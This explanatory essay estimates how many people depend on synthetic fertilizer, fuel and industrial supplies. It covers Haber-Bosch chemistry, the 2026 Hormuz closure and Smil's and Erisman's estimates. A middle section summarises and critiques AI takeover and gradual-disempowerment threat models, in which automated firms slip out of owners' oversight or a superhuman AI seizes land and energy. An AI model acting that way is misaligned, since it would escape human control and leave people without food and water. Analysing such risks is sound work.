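# How Many People Depend on Synthetic Fertilizer, Fuel and Industry to Stay Alive

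## What people depend on industry for

Most people alive today depend on industrial supplies to survive. Farmers grow much of the world's food with fertilizer that factories make using nitrogen from the air, and harvesting and shipping that food takes fossil fuel. Factory-made chemicals clean tap water and electric pumps deliver it, while clinics depend on drugs whose ingredients may cross several borders before they reach a patient. How many people would die if these supplies stopped? They could stop without anyone intending harm. A war can close a shipping lane, and an AI-run economy (one in which AI systems make most decisions about production and investment and do most of the work) could divert energy and factories to other uses.

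The usual estimate is that half of humanity depends on synthetic fertilizer. *Fertilizers*, a topic page on the website Our World in Data (Ritchie, Roser and Rosado, 2022), puts the share at "just under half". Researchers get such figures by tracing the nitrogen in food back to its sources. The result is the share of today's population whose food is attributed to one input, which is a poor estimate of how many people would die without it. People could lose or redirect a good deal of food and nitrogen without anyone starving, including animal feed, biofuel crops, waste, and fertilizer beyond what crops can use. If synthetic nitrogen fertilizer alone ran out, much less than half the population might therefore die. But the figure also leaves out diesel, electricity, chlorine and insulin, and people who lost all of those at once would face thirst and infection as well as hunger.

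### Why nitrogen limited harvests

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, chlorophyll and DNA. Air is 78% nitrogen, but most plants cannot break the triple bond that holds its atoms together in pairs. They need reactive nitrogen, a usable form such as ammonia or nitrate. Every harvest removes some of it from the field, and yields fall if it isn't replaced.

Farmers before the twentieth century had few ways to replace the nitrogen that crops took from the soil. Manure contains only nitrogen that the animal ate, so spreading it on a wheat field usually meant taking nitrogen from a pasture. Legumes such as beans and clover add new nitrogen, because bacteria in their roots convert it from the air, but a field under clover grows no wheat that season. Ships also brought guano (dried seabird droppings) from Peru and, in larger quantities from the 1840s, mined nitrate from Chile.

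Chilean nitrate was a famous import, but it supplied little of the nitrogen that crops used in 1900. Smil (1999), in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*, reconstructed that year's world harvest and found that crops took up about 11 million tonnes of nitrogen. Chilean nitrate and ammonium sulfate recovered from coke ovens together supplied less than 0.4 million tonnes, and crops would have absorbed well under half of that. Farming depended on recycled waste, legumes, and whatever nutrients came from rain and weathering rock.

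Fertilizer factories now convert more nitrogen to reactive form than farmed legumes do. The International Energy Agency's *Ammonia Technology Roadmap* (2021) attributes about 29% of all the nitrogen converted each year, on land and at sea, to fertilizer production. Farmed legumes account for about 15%.

### From natural gas to urea

The German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated the synthesis of ammonia from its elements in July 1909. Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process at the chemical company BASF, which started the first plant at Oppau in 1913. Ammonia plants still use the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, the expensive ingredient.

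An ammonia plant that runs on natural gas first removes sulfur from the gas, because sulfur would ruin the catalysts. It then mixes the gas, which is mostly methane, with steam and passes the mixture over nickel at about 800 °C, producing carbon monoxide and hydrogen (CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂). In a second stage, the plant blows in air, which supplies nitrogen and the oxygen to burn part of the gas for heat. More steam converts the carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide and produces more hydrogen (CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂), and a solvent then removes the carbon dioxide. Coal plants make a similar mixture by heating coal with oxygen and steam.

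The plant then combines nitrogen and hydrogen to make ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃). Four molecules become two and the reaction gives off heat, so high pressure and low temperature both favor ammonia. But nitrogen's triple bond rarely breaks at low temperature. Plants run at roughly 400 to 500 °C and 100 to 250 atmospheres, with an iron catalyst to speed up the reaction. Even so, only 15 to 20% of the gas reacts on each pass. The plant cools the stream until the ammonia condenses, draws it off, and recycles the rest.

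More than half of the world's ammonia becomes urea. At about 180 °C and 150 atmospheres, ammonia reacts with carbon dioxide captured from hydrogen production. The product then loses water to form urea, a white solid that is 46% nitrogen and that farmers can store in sacks.

*Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia* (Brioche, 2026), a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey, estimates that the world produced about 195 million tonnes of ammonia in 2025, containing 160 million tonnes of nitrogen. China produced 49 million tonnes of that nitrogen, and India and Russia produced 15 million each. Most of the nitrogen feeds crops. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, put the nitrogen in fertilizer at a record 115 million tonnes in 2024. The rest goes mainly into explosives, plastics and fibers.

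Ammonia production used 8.6 exajoules in 2020, only about 2% of the world's final energy consumption, according to the IEA. That included 170 billion cubic meters of natural gas, a fifth of industry's gas use and about 4% of all gas use. Making a tonne of ammonia took 41 gigajoules on average, nearly the energy in a tonne of crude oil. The best gas-fed plants use 28 gigajoules per tonne, and the theoretical minimum is 20.9, according to Smil.

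The gas is also a raw material, though. About 40% of the energy goes in as feedstock to supply hydrogen, so a plant that loses its gas can't replace it with electric heaters alone. It also needs another source of hydrogen. Hydrogen can be made from water with electricity, but the IEA counted less than 1% of production in 2020 as near-zero-emission, a category that includes this method.

### Population and cropland since 1900

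In 1900, by Smil's figures, 1.625 billion people lived on the produce of about 850 million hectares of cropland, plus grazing and fishing, with almost no mined or factory-made fertilizer. By 1999 there were 6 billion people and 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. Now there are about 8.3 billion people and roughly 1.6 billion hectares. Since 1900, population has grown fivefold while cropland has not quite doubled, so the average hectare now supports about five people instead of two.

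Most of the change came after 1950. Each hectare of American corn received, on average, less than 8 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen that year and yielded under 2.5 tonnes; by the late 1990s it received 140 kilograms and yielded 8 tonnes. In China, synthetic fertilizer supplied less than 2% of the nitrogen reaching crops in the early 1950s and 75% at the time of Smil's lecture.

*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (*Nature Geoscience*, 2008) calls nitrogen the main reason each hectare came to support more people, but notes that machinery, plant breeding and new cropping methods make its contribution hard to measure. The short-stemmed wheat and rice varieties of the 1960s gave high yields only with plenty of fertilizer, and the same fertilizer would have raised the yields of older varieties less. Because these inputs worked together, it is hard to say how much of the increase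 came from each, or what would happen if one disappeared.

### A loaf of bread and a glass of water

A loaf made with 500 grams of flour contains about 60 grams of protein, and therefore about 10 grams of nitrogen. According to the IEA, wheat in temperate climates takes up 50 to 60% of the nitrogen that farmers spread. If fertilizer supplied all the nitrogen in the flour, farmers would need to spread about 20 grams of nitrogen, or a little over 40 grams of urea. Making the ammonia for that urea would take about one megajoule, the energy in two tablespoons of diesel.

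The wheat needed phosphorus, potassium and water as well as the nitrogen in urea. Agronomists speak of the law of the minimum, which says that the scarcest nutrient sets the yield, so extra nitrogen cannot make up for a lack of the others. Factories make phosphate fertilizer by dissolving mined rock in sulfuric acid. The sulfur for the acid comes mostly from refineries and gas plants, which remove it from their products, so refining less oil and gas would soon cause a phosphate shortage too. Potash, the potassium fertilizer, needs little more than mining and crushing, but the trade is still large. USGS's *Potash* (2026) estimates that farmers used 41.6 million tonnes of it in 2025, measured as potassium oxide.

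Farming also depends on diesel, which powers tractors, combine harvesters and grain trucks. Many newer diesel engines need a urea solution to clean their exhaust, and they reduce their power when it runs out. Chemical plants make herbicides and fungicides largely from oil and gas. Mills run on electricity, and ovens run on gas or electricity. Factories grow bakers' fresh yeast, often using ammonia as the nitrogen source. The yeast has to stay cold, as do milk and meat, and large cold stores commonly use ammonia as the refrigerant. The machines used at each stage wear out, and their seals and hoses are often nitrile rubber, which is also made using ammonia.

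Tap water also depends on industry. Electric pumps lift water from a river or a well. At the treatment works, operators typically add aluminum sulfate, which makes fine dirt clump together and settle. Making aluminum sulfate requires sulfuric acid, and therefore sulfur, as does making phosphate fertilizer. After filtering the water, operators add chlorine, which kills most of the remaining germs. Chemical works make chlorine by running a current through salt water, and trucks deliver it. More pumps keep the mains under pressure so that the water reaches the kitchen. The power stations that supply the pumps need fuel, usually cooling water, and transformers that only specialized factories build.

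Some of these industries depend on each other. Miners blast rock and coal with ammonium nitrate, for which Brioche lists no practical substitute, and China makes most of its ammonia from coal. Refineries need electricity, and power stations need fuel that arrives on diesel-powered trains and ships. An estimate that removes one input at a time and adds up the damage will therefore miss the losses that one failure causes elsewhere, and it will count some people twice.

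### Inputs that failed together in 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz strained several of these links at once. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the strait, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, closed to most traffic. In May, IFA (2026), the international association of fertilizer producers, pointed out that the closure held back both finished fertilizer and the energy and raw materials for making it elsewhere. Fertilizer shipments from the Middle East fell to 994,000 tonnes in September, from 3.41 million a year earlier, according to an analyst at the data company Kpler in The National's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026).

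Bangladesh could not run four of its five urea plants because it could not get liquefied natural gas, according to EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global harvests in 2027* (2026). IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) reported that the price of sulfur had doubled to about $1,000 a tonne by July, and that the shortage was still limiting phosphate production in September. Middle Eastern diesel exports fell by more than half. Europe had the plants but gas was very expensive, and about a third of its ammonia production had stopped by late October, according to an estimate in Fertilizer International (2026).

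World harvests did not collapse, at least in the first year. In November the FAO expected nitrogen fertilizer output to fall in 2026 but wheat and maize production to stay above the five-year average, according to bianet's *Global fertilizer supplies tighten as production costs rise in Turkey*. Part of the reason is that a fertilizer shortage this year affects next year's harvest. China and Russia also filled some of the gap. The episode is good evidence about which inputs fail together, but it is weak evidence about deaths because most of the world's factories kept running and selling to farmers.

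### Three test cases and the steps of an estimate

Since the inputs are so entangled, an estimate of deaths means little until it specifies what stops. Three test cases cover the range:

- **Nitrogen-only case:** synthetic nitrogen, the fertilizer nitrogen that the Haber-Bosch process supplies, stops and everything else continues.
- **Total-loss case:** fuel, grid electricity, fertilizer, pesticides and manufactured supplies all stop for people.
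- **Gradual case:** these supplies become scarcer and dearer for people over years or decades.

The nitrogen-only case is artificial, because anything that shut every ammonia plant would probably shut much else. It is still useful, because the "half of humanity" figure seems to apply to it. In the gradual case, other buyers outbid farmers for gas and electricity, and the ammonia plants cut back without a shutdown order, much as the European ones did in 2026.

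For any of the three, the estimate proceeds in this order:

1. Specify which supplies stop, for whom, and how fast.
2. Work out what the world's fields would yield without them.
3. Count the slack, and ask how much of it people would really redirect to food.
4. Work out how much of the food reaches households when trucks, ships and cold stores lack fuel or power.
5. Add the effects on drinking water, sewage treatment, medical care and heating.
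6. Convert the shortages into excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had the shortage not happened, and count each person once: someone who would have starved in the sixth month may die of cholera in the second.

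## How an AI-run economy could stop supplying people

The first step of the estimate is to specify which supplies stop and how fast, but an AI-run economy could cut off supplies in different ways. In some published accounts, people keep buying food for decades with a growing share of their income. In others, machines seize the land and the power stations before anyone can respond. None of these accounts requires machines to hate people. They differ on who loses what and how much people can still do for themselves afterwards.

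### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a detailed scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that hold out fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, and robotic factories let them build almost anything from raw materials and electricity. Critch calls this network the "production web", and it eventually needs nothing from companies outside it.

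People do well at first. Workers who lose their jobs get generous payoffs and goods become very cheap, so it's hard to argue in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time people see the danger, they rely on the same companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run out, because the machines don't need them.

Critch also gives a fast version that takes about two years. By the end of the first year, automated organizations are building 100,000 free houses a day, and their robotic farms feed a large share of humanity at no charge. In the second year, they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. The robotic farms may matter more than the factories for estimating deaths, because ordinary farmers can't compete with free food and many would quit. If the robotic farms then stopped, few working farms would be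 left to feed people.

The least convincing step in the story is the one from cheap goods to no goods. If the software did what the companies' owners wanted, the owners would presumably take some of the output as food. Critch answers that training has given the software objectives that nobody can read and that only roughly match "maximizing production". Owners might also give up control gradually, letting an automated manager act without consulting them because consultation is slow. They could plausibly lose oversight of a company this way, but it's less clear why they would stop getting dividends.

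Three years later, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gave a different reason this could happen. He expects 1 to 10% of humanity to accept an economy that serves machines, and to gain power from it until they die too. He puts the chance of extinction by this route at 50%, on top of 35% for losing control of one of the first highly capable systems. He places most of the 50% between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

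These are personal forecasts. Critch bases part of the argument on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, some of whom told him that AI should replace humanity. The 50% also covers pollution and war, so it is not an estimate of the chance that people lose their supplies. One reader objected that technology good enough to replace every human industry would probably kill people sooner in some other way. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within ten years, but his forecast also included slower ones.

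### Losing customers, then losing supply

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies provide for people mainly because they depend on people's work and spending. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, and companies sell to whoever has the money instead. The argument doesn't require a hostile machine or a group of people who welcome humanity's end.

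The outcome could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people might own shares or receive a basic income and live well, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies stop running the supply chains that people need because other business is more profitable. The prices of necessities rise unevenly and some necessities then become unavailable, though entertainment might stay cheap throughout.

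A slow fall in people's incomes can end in the sudden loss of a supply chain. A factory that makes insulin or chlorine has fixed costs, so it may close when half its customers can no longer pay, cutting off the half who still can. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that weaken society until one event sets off a catastrophe.

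All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stalled for a long time, people would still have jobs and time to change the rules.

### Takeover

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a way this could happen outside the market, in which an AI much more capable than people takes what it needs for its own ends. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such AIs don't care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side effect". The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI would therefore have little reason to keep people to do its work.

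A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven. The review left open how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system. These questions affect the likelihood of a takeover more than the number of deaths if one happens, because people could not grow crops, even with fertilizer, if an AI took the farmland and water.

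### Outbidding people for gas

The market routes work through prices. As a rough example, suppose a computer chip rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. It earns about $1,400 per megawatt-hour, so an owner who has already bought the chip gains from running it at any electricity price below that. Factories normally pay something like $100 per megawatt-hour. A gas-fired power station burns about 7 gigajoules of gas to generate a megawatt-hour, so if power sold for $1,400, its operator could pay nearly $200 a gigajoule for gas, ignoring other costs. At that price, the gas needed to make a tonne of ammonia would cost more than $5,000 even at the most efficient plant, while a tonne of ammonia normally sells for several hundred dollars.

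The ammonia plant would have to close only if its customers couldn't pay. Making the ammonia needed for a loaf of bread takes about a megajoule, so gas at $200 a gigajoule would add about 20 cents to the price of the loaf. A pensioner in Ohio could afford that. A family living on two or three dollars a day could not afford it at every meal, especially since diesel, pumped water and land would cost more too. In this example, who gets fed depends much more on people's incomes than on how much power the machines use.

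### Wages below subsistence

For most people, income means wages. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), considers what happens to them once machines can do every job, including physical work. He starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

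wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

AI workers add to L, and because a is less than 1, adding labor lowers the wage. For example, if a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and AI multiplies the supply of labor by 100 before anyone can build more factories, the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage falls by only 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would cancel the fall. Barnett thinks technology could keep up for many years, but in the long run he expects invention to slow while land and energy stay scarce.

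The same formula gives a bleaker result for food. The rent on a hectare is c · Y / W, which rises 63-fold in the example where labor and capital both grow. An hour's pay then rents one-hundredth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change that ratio, because A raises wages and rents by the same proportion. Keeping food affordable would require growing far more on each hectare or making food without farmland. But the formula assumes that land always earns a tenth of all income. If machines had little use for farmland, its rent would rise much less.

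In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, workers died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. Barnett argues that AI removes this floor on wages because more machines can replace the workers who die. The lowest possible wage then depends on the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The formula supports the direction of the change but not those odds. Nearer-term projections are far milder. In the extreme case of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs grows faster than it would have otherwise.

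### Horses after the tractor

Horses are the usual example of workers whose labor stopped covering the cost of their food. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules on farms around 1915, and growing their feed took roughly a quarter of the harvested cropland. By 1960 about 3 million were left. A horse could pull a plow as well in 1950 as in 1910, but a tractor did the work more cheaply. Tractors ran on fuel instead of feed, so farmers put the land that had grown feed to other uses.

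The number of horses fell by about 5% a year. Farmers could manage much of that by breeding fewer foals, though they also sent many animals to slaughter. Human numbers can't fall that fast without extra deaths. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so even if all births stopped, the population would shrink by less than 1% in the first year. If supplies shrank by 5% a year, people might cover the difference for a while by redirecting food or wasting less of it, but after that people would die of the shortage.

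Millions of horses live in the United States today, mostly for riding. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horses that outlived their economic use survived because people like having them around. An AI that liked having people around would keep them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one. Some people hope that an AI would spare them simply because feeding them takes few resources. The comparison with horses is limited because people, unlike horses, can own land and shares and vote for pensions.

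### Comparative advantage, capital and taxes

Barnett accepts the principle of comparative advantage, economists' standard reply to fears about machines taking all the work, but points out that it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Under this principle, even if AI is better at everything, people will be less far behind at some tasks, and both sides gain if people specialize in those. But suppose a machine does in six minutes what takes a person an hour, and machine time costs $1 an hour. Nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour, which is too little to live on even though both sides gain from the trade.

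If machine time were worth $1,000 an hour, the same person could earn up to $100. Comparative advantage therefore protects people best when computing is scarce and valuable. A shortage of chips would keep human pay up without making bread more expensive, but a shortage of electricity would support wages while also raising the cost of fertilizer and pumped water.

People could also live on something other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to leave most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, partly because people also earn income from investments. They published this on the blog of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automating work. Their point about investments is sound for people who have them, but a farm laborer in Malawi who owns no shares would get nothing from a boom in chip stocks and would pay more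 for urea. Barnett also concedes in his Epoch AI piece that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

That leaves taxes and transfers. A government could tax AI profits and send everyone a check, and a fast-growing economy would make that easier to afford. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing this. States have depended on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, and on officials who can refuse an order. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses machines for policing needs far less from its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those funded by oil, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

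Kuwait collects little tax from its citizens and still supports them generously, so a government can keep feeding people whose taxes it doesn't need. But Kuwait does much less for people who aren't its citizens, and governments would likewise share AI profits mainly with their own citizens. A country with no AI companies would have little to tax. Its people would need help from foreign governments that owe them nothing, while food and fuel were becoming more expensive.

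The economists' reply is therefore strong for citizens of rich countries where property is secure and elections still influence the government. It fails for people who have only their labor to sell, as many of the poor do today, if their government has no AI profits to share or no longer has a reason to share them.

### Data centers today

Data centers still use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the total, and in 2025 it projected that their share would reach almost 3% by 2030. Ammonia plants, which use mostly gas and coal, consumed nearly six times as much energy in 2020 as data centers did in 2024. Most data centers also still serve people, running websites and payment systems as well as AI.

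Competition with data centers for electricity has already raised household bills in parts of the US, but it has not cut off households' supply. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 US states and Washington, DC, pays power stations in advance to be available. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed more than $9 billion of the resulting $14.7 billion total cost to data centers.

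The European ammonia plants that stopped in 2026 are a better example of being outbid for gas. A war caused that shortage, rather than data centers, but a plant manager who can't afford gas has the same choice whatever the cause.

### Matching the routes to the test cases

| Route | Closest test case | Speed | Warning | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual case, with total loss where supply chains close | Years to decades | Long, but easy to misread | Land and savings, until they have to sell |
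| Production web, slow version | Gradual case, then total loss | Years or longer | Cheap goods hide the danger | Less and less that works without the companies |
| Production web, fast version | Total-loss case | About two years | Months | Houses, but few working farms |
| Takeover | Total-loss case at best | Probably fast | Perhaps none | Possibly nothing |

No route matches the nitrogen-only case for long. The closest match is the early part of a gradual squeeze on gas, when ammonia plants may shut before most other users because gas is also their raw material. Takeover doesn't fit the total-loss case exactly, because that case assumes people keep their fields, and an AI with a use for the land would take those too. The total-loss estimate is therefore a minimum for takeover.

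The speed of a cutoff matters because farmers can adjust only at certain times of year. A farmer who learns in January that there will be no urea in spring can plant more beans and less corn, but by May the corn is already in the ground. Over ten years, a country could rebuild its herds for manure or train people to farm by hand. It could also build ammonia plants that make hydrogen from water, if it could still afford the electricity.

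In a simplified trajectory that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do every job. A government that watched only wages would see them rising until shortly before the collapse. Prices for farmland, gas and fertilizer relative to the incomes of the poorest would probably give an earlier warning. Even that might not leave enough time to act, because people would have to agree on what the warning meant, and the companies that gained from the change would have money to spend on disputing it.

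The last setting is what people may still do for themselves. Farmers in 1900 used almost no synthetic fertilizer, but they had draft animals and knew how to work without engines. Modern farmers would need time to regain both, and they would need to keep the land. People would also need freedom to organize, because much of the slack in the food supply belongs to someone else. A town council could requisition a silo of cattle feed and turn the grain into porridge, but not if the silo belongs to an automated company and machines guard the gate.

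## How the estimate that half of humanity lives on synthetic nitrogen is derived

Estimates of deaths in the nitrogen-only case usually start from the claim that half of humanity depends on synthetic nitrogen. Researchers have reached figures near one half in three ways: by tracing the nitrogen in food back to its sources, by comparing modern farming with farming around 1900, and by measuring what crops yield on plots that get no fertilizer. The arithmetic is simple, but the first method alone can give answers from about 30% to about 60%, depending on which nitrogen is counted as synthetic.

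### The nitrogen balance

The best-known figures come from Vaclav Smil of the University of Manitoba. For the mid-1990s he drew up a nitrogen balance, an account of all the nitrogen entering and leaving the world's cropland. In *Nitrogen in crop production* (1999), he estimated that about 170 million tonnes reached cropland each year. The true figure could have been anywhere from 151 to 186 million, because nobody measures most of these flows directly. The account looks roughly like this:

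| Nitrogen reaching cropland, mid-1990s | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Synthetic fertilizer | 78 |
| Bacteria, mostly in the roots of legumes | 33 |
| Manure and crop residues | 32 |
| Rain, dust, irrigation water and seed | 27 |
| Total | 170 |

Synthetic fertilizer supplied 46% of the nitrogen that reached the fields, and Smil gave a likely range of 44 to 51%. Crops and their residues contained about 85 million tonnes of nitrogen, half of what reached the fields. Much of the rest washed into rivers and the ground, and more escaped into the air. Nitrogen in a grain of wheat looks the same whether it came from urea or clover, so Smil assumed crops took up each kind in proportion to its share of the supply.

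The food available to people contained 24.5 million tonnes of nitrogen, nearly all of it in protein. About 21 million tonnes came from cropland, either directly in plants or through animals that ate crops. Pastures and fish supplied the rest. Cropland's share was therefore about 85%, and the remaining step is one multiplication:

0.85 × (0.44 to 0.51) = 37 to 43% of the world's food protein

Nearly everyone eats a mixture of protein that depends on synthetic nitrogen and protein that doesn't, so 40% of the protein doesn't translate directly into 40% of the people. Smil therefore looked at low-income countries separately. In rich countries, almost 100 grams of protein a day were available per person, more than half of it from animals, and he thought fertilizer there had mostly added meat and milk to diets that were already good enough. In low-income countries the average was 66 grams, with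 only 18 from animals.

Low-income countries used about two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, which supplied 55% of the nitrogen reaching their fields. Crops supplied 92% of their people's protein. Multiplying the two percentages gives 51%, so synthetic nitrogen accounted for about half of the protein they ate. Half the protein for some 4.4 billion people is equivalent to all the protein for 2.2 billion, or roughly 40% of the world's population in 1996. Smil wrote that these people depended on the Haber-Bosch process "for their very survival".

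That is a better argument than the global average, since it leaves out the meat eaten by people who could easily eat less. But most of the 4.4 billion got some of their protein from food grown with synthetic nitrogen and some from food grown with natural sources such as clover, so the 2.2 billion are not a separate group who lived entirely on synthetic nitrogen. How many people would starve without synthetic fertilizer depends on how they would share the remaining food.

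### Counting the same nitrogen differently

Crops take up a smaller share of the nitrogen in fertilizer than of the nitrogen from all sources combined. Researchers can measure this share by making fertilizer with nitrogen-15, a rare, heavier form of the element, and testing how much of it ends up in the plants. In field trials, rice, corn and wheat typically take up well under half of the fertilizer nitrogen, and Asian rice may take up as little as 30%. The IEA's figure of 50 to 60% for temperate wheat is at the high end.

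If crops recover 40% of fertilizer nitrogen on average, they would have taken up 31 million of the 78 million tonnes, or 37% of the 85 million tonnes in the crops. Multiplying by 0.85 gives 31% of food protein instead of 40%. This correction is probably too large, because many trials track the fertilizer only into the first crop, and some of it stays in the soil and feeds later ones.

Smil's earlier estimate was lower. In *Global population and the nitrogen cycle*, published in *Scientific American*, Smil (1997) estimated that fertilizer supplied 40% of the nitrogen that crops took up and that crops supplied 75% of the nitrogen in protein. Multiplying these gives 30%, which he described as about a third, and he concluded that at least two billion people were alive because of the Haber-Bosch process. The increase from 30% to 40% two years later came almost entirely from new estimates of the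 same flows, so any figure of this kind could be off by ten percentage points or more.

How manure is counted could push the estimate the other way, because much of the nitrogen in manure and crop residues originally came from a factory. Einarsson's *Nitrogen in the Food System* separates this recycled nitrogen from new nitrogen, which factories or bacteria have just converted from the air. Farms always lose some nitrogen, and only new nitrogen can replace it.

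If only fertilizer and bacteria count as sources of new nitrogen, synthetic fertilizer supplied 78 of 111 million tonnes in the mid-1990s, or 70%. The last row of the table is harder to classify because some of the nitrogen in rain is ammonia that escaped from farms, and some comes from engines and power stations. Treating the whole row as new nitrogen lowers the synthetic share to 57%. Multiplying both shares by 0.85 gives an estimate that synthetic nitrogen accounts for between 48 and 60% of food protein.

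Which figure to use depends on how long the shortage has lasted. A farmer who can't buy urea this spring still has manure from animals that ate last year's harvest, so it makes sense at first to count manure as a separate source. After several poor harvests there would be less feed, fewer animals and less manure, so the higher figures would describe the loss better.

### Farming as it was in 1900

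Smil checked his result by calculating how many people the farming methods of 1900 could feed on modern cropland. In 1900, the world had 1.625 billion people and 850 million hectares of cropland, or 1.9 people per hectare. At that rate, the 1.5 billion hectares cultivated in the late 1990s would have fed 2.9 billion people. He added about 300 million for food from grazing and fishing, for a total of 3.2 billion, or 53% of the 6 billion people then alive.

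Those 3.2 billion would have eaten as people did in 1900, a diet Smil considered generally inadequate. On the average diet of the 1990s, the same farms would feed only 2.4 billion, or 40%.

This 40% is the share of people whom farmers could feed without fertilizer, which leaves 60% whom they couldn't. At the diets of 1900, the share they couldn't feed falls to 47%. The 40% from the nitrogen balance is the share who depend on fertilizer, so the two methods agree less closely than the matching numbers suggest.

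A bigger problem is that much more than fertilizer has changed since 1900. Farmers now have better crop varieties, weedkillers, tractors and far more irrigation, and they would keep all of these if they lost only synthetic nitrogen. Tractors also freed the land that used to grow feed for horses. Going back to 1.9 people per hectare removes these gains along with the fertilizer, so it exaggerates what people would lose.

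Farming without synthetic fertilizer could also support more than the average of 1.9 people per hectare. Smil noted that China supported five or six people per hectare early in the twentieth century, and that the fertile parts of northwestern Europe had supported about five in the nineteenth. Those farmers had good land, and they worked very hard to recycle waste and grow legumes. Most of the world's cropland is drier or colder, but in 1900 many farmers with plenty of land had no reason to try for such yields.

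Prairie soils had built up a large store of nitrogen over thousands of years, and plowing released it. Einarsson reports that in North America this release probably peaked in the late 1800s, at a rate not far below the rate at which farmers apply synthetic nitrogen to the same land today. Some harvests in 1900 therefore depended partly on nitrogen that nobody can use again, and farmers without fertilizer today might not be able to match them on that land.

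Adding 300 million people for food from grazing and fishing is also doubtful. The 1.625 billion people of 1900 already ate fish and grazing animals, so the figure of 1.9 people per hectare includes some of that food. The addition is justified only if grazing and fishing have grown faster than cropland. Without it, the farming methods of 1900 would feed 48% of the 1999 population instead of 53%.

### People per hectare

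Most current versions of the claim come from *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, in which Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues made a similar comparison. They estimated that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They assumed that without the additional nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. From this they concluded that nitrogen fertilizer fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008.

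They published the assumption without a formula, but simple arithmetic comes close to their result for 2008:

1 − (1.9 × 1.2) / 4.3 = 0.47

For 2000, 6.1 billion people on 1.5 billion hectares is about 4.07 people per hectare. Putting that in place of 4.3 gives 44%, the same as the published figure. This is a reconstruction, but it reproduces both results well enough to show how much depends on the 20%:

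| Assumed gain from other improvements | Share credited to synthetic nitrogen in 2008 |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 12% |

Erisman and colleagues gave no evidence for 20% in particular. It is a reasonable guess if new varieties and irrigation do little for a crop short of nitrogen. But a farmer with modern seed, good weed control and clover in the rotation could probably beat 1908 yields by more than 20%.

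The estimate also tends to rise over time, because the formula counts any improvement since 2000 as an effect of nitrogen, even if it came from better seed or more careful farming. A hectare now supports about 5.2 people, and the same formula gives 56%. American corn growers harvested 42 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertilizer nitrogen in 1980 and 57 by 2000, so something besides extra fertilizer was raising their yields.

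This estimate also doesn't independently support Smil's. His figures for 1900 also work out to 1.9 people per hectare, and Erisman and colleagues cited his 40% and said their result was consistent with it. Their method is close to his comparison with 1900, but adds an allowance for other progress.

### Plots without fertilizer

Agronomists can avoid most of this bookkeeping by leaving part of a field unfertilized. The most famous trial is Broadbalk, at Rothamsted in England, where researchers have grown wheat since 1843. Some plots get phosphorus and potassium but no nitrogen. They yield a little over a third as much wheat as plots that get all three nutrients.

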